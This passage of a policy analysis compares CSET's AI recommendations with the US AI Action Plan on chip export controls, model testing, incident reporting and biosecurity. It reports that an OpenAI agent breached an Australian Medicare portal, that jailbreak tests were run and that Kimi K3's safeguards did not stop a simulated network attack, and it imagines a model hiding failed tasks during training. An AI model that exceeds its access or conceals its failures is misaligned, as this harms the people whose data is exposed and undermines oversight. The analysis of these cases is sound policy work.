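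None of this shows a foreign company removing American parts to escape the FDPR. CSET's prediction is plausible, especially over ten years or more, but the Plan's view may be right for the next two or three. Regular assessments would also help, since BIS could ask foreign manufacturers whether their new designs use fewer American components and why.

### Chip rules since 2025

US chip policy has since become looser in some ways and stricter in others. Mondaq's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy* noted that in 2025 the government arranged for two major chip designers to sell to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The government loosened the controls again late that year, but in April 2026 the commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn thought Beijing preferred to build up its own industry even if this meant short-term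 shortages. The expectation that looser rules would keep China dependent on American chips had so far proved wrong, and CSET wanted BIS to test assumptions of this sort in advance.

In November 2026 the government tightened the rules on remote access. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. A location check can't detect this, because a chip in Malaysia stays there when an engineer in Beijing uses it. As Morrison Foerster explain, a company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if someone later uses chips that are already abroad for this purpose.

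The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Operators must add up the computing power of data centres they have linked to work as one, which stops them from staying under the limit by splitting a customer's work between buildings. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

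The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government sees a risk of diversion, but it exempts many American-owned operations. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the FDPR for advanced computing.

BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing limits on chip exports. CSET had wanted BIS to assess new controls, but BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this one. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Officials may have assessed the rule carefully in private, but companies had no chance to challenge the final threshold before they had to comply with it.

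In 2024, BIS proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and monitor the training of some AI models. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, CSET researchers Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the monitoring until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. They also wanted BIS to explain its aims more clearly. Their concern about acting before allies do also applies to the November rule, because a Chinese company that loses access to one data centre can look for another that has no American chips.

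### Intelligence from public sources

CSET thought the government had too little information about China's AI industry to know whether Chinese companies are finding such alternatives. Companies and universities, many of them abroad, do most AI development, and CSET argued that no organisation inside or outside the government had a full view of it. The intelligence agencies still concentrated on secret sources, and other agencies had hardly any capacity to study public ones.

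CSET called for a major investment in open-source intelligence, which analysts gather from publicly or commercially available material. This material would include research papers, patents, market studies, and data on supply chains, investment and jobs. The work would pay special attention to China, including its government bodies, state investment funds, universities and technology companies. CSET said China had its own system of about 100,000 people monitoring American military and civilian research through open sources. It also argued that poor tracking of Chinese AI weakened American export controls, trade policy, research security and industrial policy.

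In the etching machine example, this could mean looking for job advertisements from Chinese companies starting to make power supplies, or for patents on new designs. These clues might appear well before the first Chinese power supply reached a factory. They can also mislead, because a company may patent something it never manages to produce, and officials may exaggerate progress to attract funding.

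The Plan partly matches this proposal. The intelligence agencies would work with CAISI, the Energy Department and White House officials to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies would also regularly compare how far American and rival security establishments have adopted AI. But the Plan doesn't commit to making more use of open sources. It also focuses on advanced projects and security agencies rather than the whole Chinese industry, so a small supplier of chipmaking parts could easily escape notice.

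CSET has a stake in this argument because its own work is analysing data on emerging technology. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) had also proposed a dedicated open-source intelligence body, along with a national centre for economic and technological intelligence.

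## Testing AI systems, reporting incidents and protecting the public

### Testing models

CSET and the White House nearly agreed on how to test AI. CSET wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became CAISI in June 2025, to develop benchmarks for a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards), its usefulness to someone making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and its ability to deceive. It wanted NSF and similar funders to pay for basic research on evaluating and controlling agents, which are AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. Other agencies would contribute expertise, such as the NSA's knowledge of offensive hacking and the Energy Department's ability to test for nuclear and radiological risks.

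The Plan puts CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, working with their developers and other agencies. NIST, NSF and the Energy Department would support the science of evaluation, and the Defense Department's research agency would lead a programme on understanding and controlling models. This matches most of what CSET wanted. The main gap is deception, which does not come up in AGORA's copy of the text.

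CAISI has had few resources for the job. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CSET's submission gave no dollar figure for AISI, or for anything else, to compare this with.

The centre has also lost staff. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By October the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics told the AP that the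 White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

Most of the model evaluations the centre has published since the Plan came out have been of Chinese systems. The first, in September 2025, covered DeepSeek's models, and NIST presented it as a response to the Plan's instructions. In April 2026, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models. In July, CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it. GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and anyone who runs it on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

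That assessment covered jailbreaks and one kind of weapons risk, two of the subjects on CSET's list. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed later that month with a more detailed test of hacking. The testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so a real company would probably be a harder target.

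This was also a rare public look at how the centre rates American models, which it tested with their safeguards switched off. The centre still publishes some safety reports, although the AP reported that Congress began asking in August why it had stopped. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a page on the mid-August model GLM-5.3 and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help AI gives people with a task, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

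The public still knows little about what the government has found in the strongest American systems. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that officials had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it. Later that month, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) said that safety claims still relied entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they had chosen. It is reasonable to keep some results secret, such as a method for getting weapons advice out of a model, but harder to justify keeping the testing procedure secret.

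### Testing what the government buys

CSET also wanted agencies to demand evidence from companies that sell them AI. A vendor might have to name the benchmarks it used and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for failures. Government employees could try the product before an agency bought it, and agencies could set a minimum level of performance.

The Plan partly matches this. NIST would publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, but vendors would have no general duty to supply test results. That leaves more of the testing to the agencies, and a small agency may not have anyone who can do it. CAISI has since agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate models for USAi, its platform for giving agencies access to AI, which could spare each agency from repeating the same tests. In July 2026 NIST also announced a programme that grades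 models in selected areas on private data, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Many frontier companies publish frameworks for managing the risks of their models. CSET thought that these lacked detail and that companies could easily weaken or abandon them under competitive pressure, which was another reason it wanted official standards. It asked AISI to write standards for areas such as safety testing before release, cybersecurity and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises specific precautions if a model reaches a specific level of ability. The Plan includes developing standards for AI in fields such as healthcare and energy, but not standards for how frontier companies manage risk.

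### Reporting incidents

CSET proposed two reporting schemes, one of which would be compulsory and cover federal agencies' sensitive uses of AI, such as delivering government services or predicting whether an offender will commit another crime. Agencies would track failures, investigate their causes and use the findings to prevent repeats. Vendors would have to tell the agency about an incident within 24 hours of discovering it.

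The other scheme was for high-risk industries, including healthcare, transport, finance, housing and insurance. Each industry's regulator would decide what counted as an incident, investigate and publish lessons. CSET called this scheme "hybrid". *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier CSET paper, uses the term for a mixture of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In that paper, CSET wanted reports to go to an independent body. Under the 2025 submission, vendors would report to the agency that bought the product, which may be less keen to publicise a failure of its own.

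Suppose an agency uses a vendor's system to decide benefit applications. On 1 March a software update makes the system count some one-off payments as monthly income. An engineer at the vendor notices the mistake on 20 March, after the system has wrongly turned down 2,000 people.

Under CSET's scheme, the vendor would have until 21 March to tell the agency. The agency could then suspend the update, reopen the 2,000 cases and warn other agencies that use the product. It would then investigate why nobody caught the error before the update went out. One weakness is that the deadline runs from discovery, so a vendor that never checks its decisions has nothing to report. Complaints from applicants would help, since forty similar ones in the first week of March might have led the agency to the problem before the vendor noticed it.

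The Plan would handle the same case differently. It would add AI to incident response teams' standards and technical tools, and to CISA's playbooks for how agencies respond to cybersecurity incidents. An agency's security chief would have to consult its AI chief, its privacy officials and CAISI. But no one has attacked the benefits system, so the security team may have no reason to get involved. If a hacker had altered the income records, the playbook would be very useful, and CSET's 24-hour notice would be only the first step in the response.

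The Plan mentions systems that fail, so an agency could read it more broadly. But its specific recommendations are about security teams and sharing information on vulnerabilities, and it creates no duty to report AI incidents. It partly matches CSET's proposal on attacks against AI systems. For ordinary errors like the one in the benefits office, it includes none of CSET's reporting schemes.

NIST has begun to fill this gap. At a May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separated attacks on AI from "AI-induced incidents", in which the use or malfunction of AI causes harm. They planned to update existing cybersecurity advice for attacks and to write new recommendations for misuse and malfunction. The benefits error fits their definition of an AI-induced incident but might not get much attention, since they meant to concentrate on harm to national security and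 public safety. Both efforts deal with how to respond to incidents, whereas another presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026), treats reporting separately, as a formal notice to a government body within a set time. The centre has since published practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate models.

### Should reports be compulsory?

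The main argument against compulsory reporting is that it may make companies less open. The law firm Wiley raised this concern in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, which discusses a 2026 proposal in Congress for the Defense Department. Wiley thought the proposal's definitions were extremely broad, that it could slow the department's adoption of AI, and that contractors might hesitate to share unfinished models if they then had to report every vulnerability. A 24-hour deadline is also a practical problem because a vendor may not know by then whether the cause is a fault in the model, bad data or a mistake by the agency's staff.

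In *Message Incoming* (2024), Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed a voluntary national hub instead. Voluntary schemes can work well for near misses. American pilots, for instance, can report them to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. But a company has good reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure, and its competitors may then repeat it.

Another option is a compromise that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggested requiring reports of deaths, disruption to critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, while keeping reports of near misses voluntary. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers how mandatory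 thresholds and voluntary channels might work together. It also compares agencies that regulate with agencies that don't, since a company may speak more freely to an agency that doesn't regulate.

CSET's case seems strongest for government vendors, because the government can put the 24-hour rule in their contracts and a first notice need only state what the vendor knows so far. The wider scheme is harder to judge. CSET left each regulator to define an incident, so nobody can yet estimate the burden. Some regulators might also need new powers. In earlier work, CSET had called on Congress to make reporting compulsory for firms.

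The government had adopted neither scheme by November 2025, when CSET researchers again argued for mandatory reporting (Mitchell, 2025, *Georgetown researchers recommend mandatory AI incident reporting to help manage risks*). A year later, a technology policy coalition was still asking the incoming Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

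States have gone further, although mostly for the largest developers. A California law signed in September 2025 requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, allows 72 hours. Both laws address catastrophic risks from frontier models, whereas most of CSET's high-risk industries would produce smaller and more frequent failures.

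OpenAI has disclosed some incidents itself. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most from May or June. In one case an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, three months later, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). CSET's rule for federal vendors would not have covered this case, since OpenAI was not running the portal for an American agency.

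### What developers know

Another CSET proposal would have been more relevant to OpenAI's agents. CSET argued that important information about frontier AI was confined to companies, and proposed a reporting programme to collect it. The programme could require companies to provide details of their training procedures and environments, any unexpected or worrying capabilities they found in new models, their evaluations, and their model specifications. A specification, which some companies call a constitution, describes how a developer wants its model to behave.

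A developer might notice during training that its model has started to hide failed tasks. A government tester given the finished model and a list of questions about weapons would probably miss this. If the developer reported the behaviour, the tester would know to look for it and could compare it with the specification to see whether the training had gone wrong.

The Plan's partnerships with developers partly match this proposal. CAISI would work with developers on evaluations and on protecting their technology from theft, and a new centre led by the Department of Homeland Security would share information about AI security threats. These arrangements give officials access to models and warn them about attackers, but do not give them regular reports on how companies train their systems. In September 2026 Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety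 pact. ABC News noted that his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

The White House has good reason to be cautious, because a government file on every leading company's training methods would be very attractive to foreign spies. Collecting the most valuable secrets in one place would also be inconsistent with worrying about Chinese copying of American AI. But the items on CSET's list vary in sensitivity. Several companies already publish their model specifications, and a brief warning about an unexpected capability need not reveal how the company trained the model. The government could require those two items and leave the training details with the company.

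CSET also thought allies could help with this, and suggested exchanging information about frontier capabilities with Britain's AI institute. The Plan's recommendations on testing frontier models don't mention allies, but the joint test of Kimi K3 is the kind of cooperation CSET suggested.

### Appeals and whistleblowers

CSET wanted a standard way for people to challenge decisions that AI had helped to make, partly because people who can't correct a mistake may not trust the technology enough to accept it. Appeals would also help agencies find errors. In the benefits example, each successful appeal would help one person and give the agency a clue about what had gone wrong with the other 1,999 cases.

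The Plan does not mention such a route. But in April 2025 the White House budget office had already told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to offer appeals or other remedies to people affected by "high-impact" AI, so the omission may matter less for federal decisions than it seems. The larger gap is in private decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that provided for appeals against many of these decisions, with human review where technically feasible, but legislators postponed it in 2025.

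The Plan also omits whistleblower protection. CSET asked the administration to protect employees of AI companies from retaliation and to set up a secure hotline. An employee could use it to report, for example, that a company had failed to disclose a capability that threatened national security.

A hotline alone would do little for someone who reported a danger that broke no law. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and few laws impose duties on frontier developers. CSET's company reporting programme would have created duties whose breach an employee could report. Without such duties, a whistleblower law has to cover dangers as well as offences. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would do this by protecting employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or serious dangers to the public. California's 2025 law protects some frontier-company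 employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. This channel falls short of what CSET wanted, because employees may not trust the company to investigate itself. The Defense Department proposal that Wiley criticised would also combine incident reporting with whistleblower protection.

### Biosecurity

AI could make it easier for amateurs to produce biological weapons, or for experts to design more dangerous ones. CSET thought policy should begin by defining which capabilities were worrying. This is difficult because a pathogen can be harmless under some conditions and dangerous under others, and the risk depends on who is using the model. CSET therefore proposed threat profiles, each describing a combination of user, AI tool and intended outcome. A novice with a chatbot might need step-by-step help, so the developer could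 train the chatbot to refuse. An experienced virologist with a specialised design model doesn't need that help, so limiting who can use the model might work better.

CSET wanted safeguards throughout a model's life. Developers could filter dangerous material out of the training data, test models before release, restrict access to them, monitor their use and provide a way to report harm. CSET also wanted future rules to state whether they covered models trained only on biological or chemical data. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that these models pose different risks from the language models that make up most frontier systems. If CAISI tested only frontier chatbots, it could miss a small biology model from a university.

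The Plan recommends testing frontier models for biological risks, which partly matches CSET's approach, but its most specific measure applies later, when someone orders the synthetic DNA or RNA they may need to build a pathogen. The Plan would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy this material only from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on institutions' assurances. Suppliers would also share data on suspicious customers, which could expose someone who had split an order among several companies so that no single piece looked dangerous.

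CSET's submission argued for defences against biological threats whether or not AI was involved, but it did not name DNA screening. The Plan is stronger on this point because screening can stop someone who learned from textbooks without using AI. It can also stop someone who used an open model with the safeguards removed, which CSET's controls on models could not easily do.

CSET's measures would catch some risks that screening orders would miss. A chatbot's refusal might discourage a novice well before there was an order to screen, and monitoring could reveal a user who asks about one dangerous step after another. Screening may also miss a harmful sequence that AI has designed to look unlike anything on a supplier's list, so testing design models for this ability would be useful. The Plan's rule applies only to institutions that receive federal research money, so a private buyer could still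 go to a supplier that doesn't screen.
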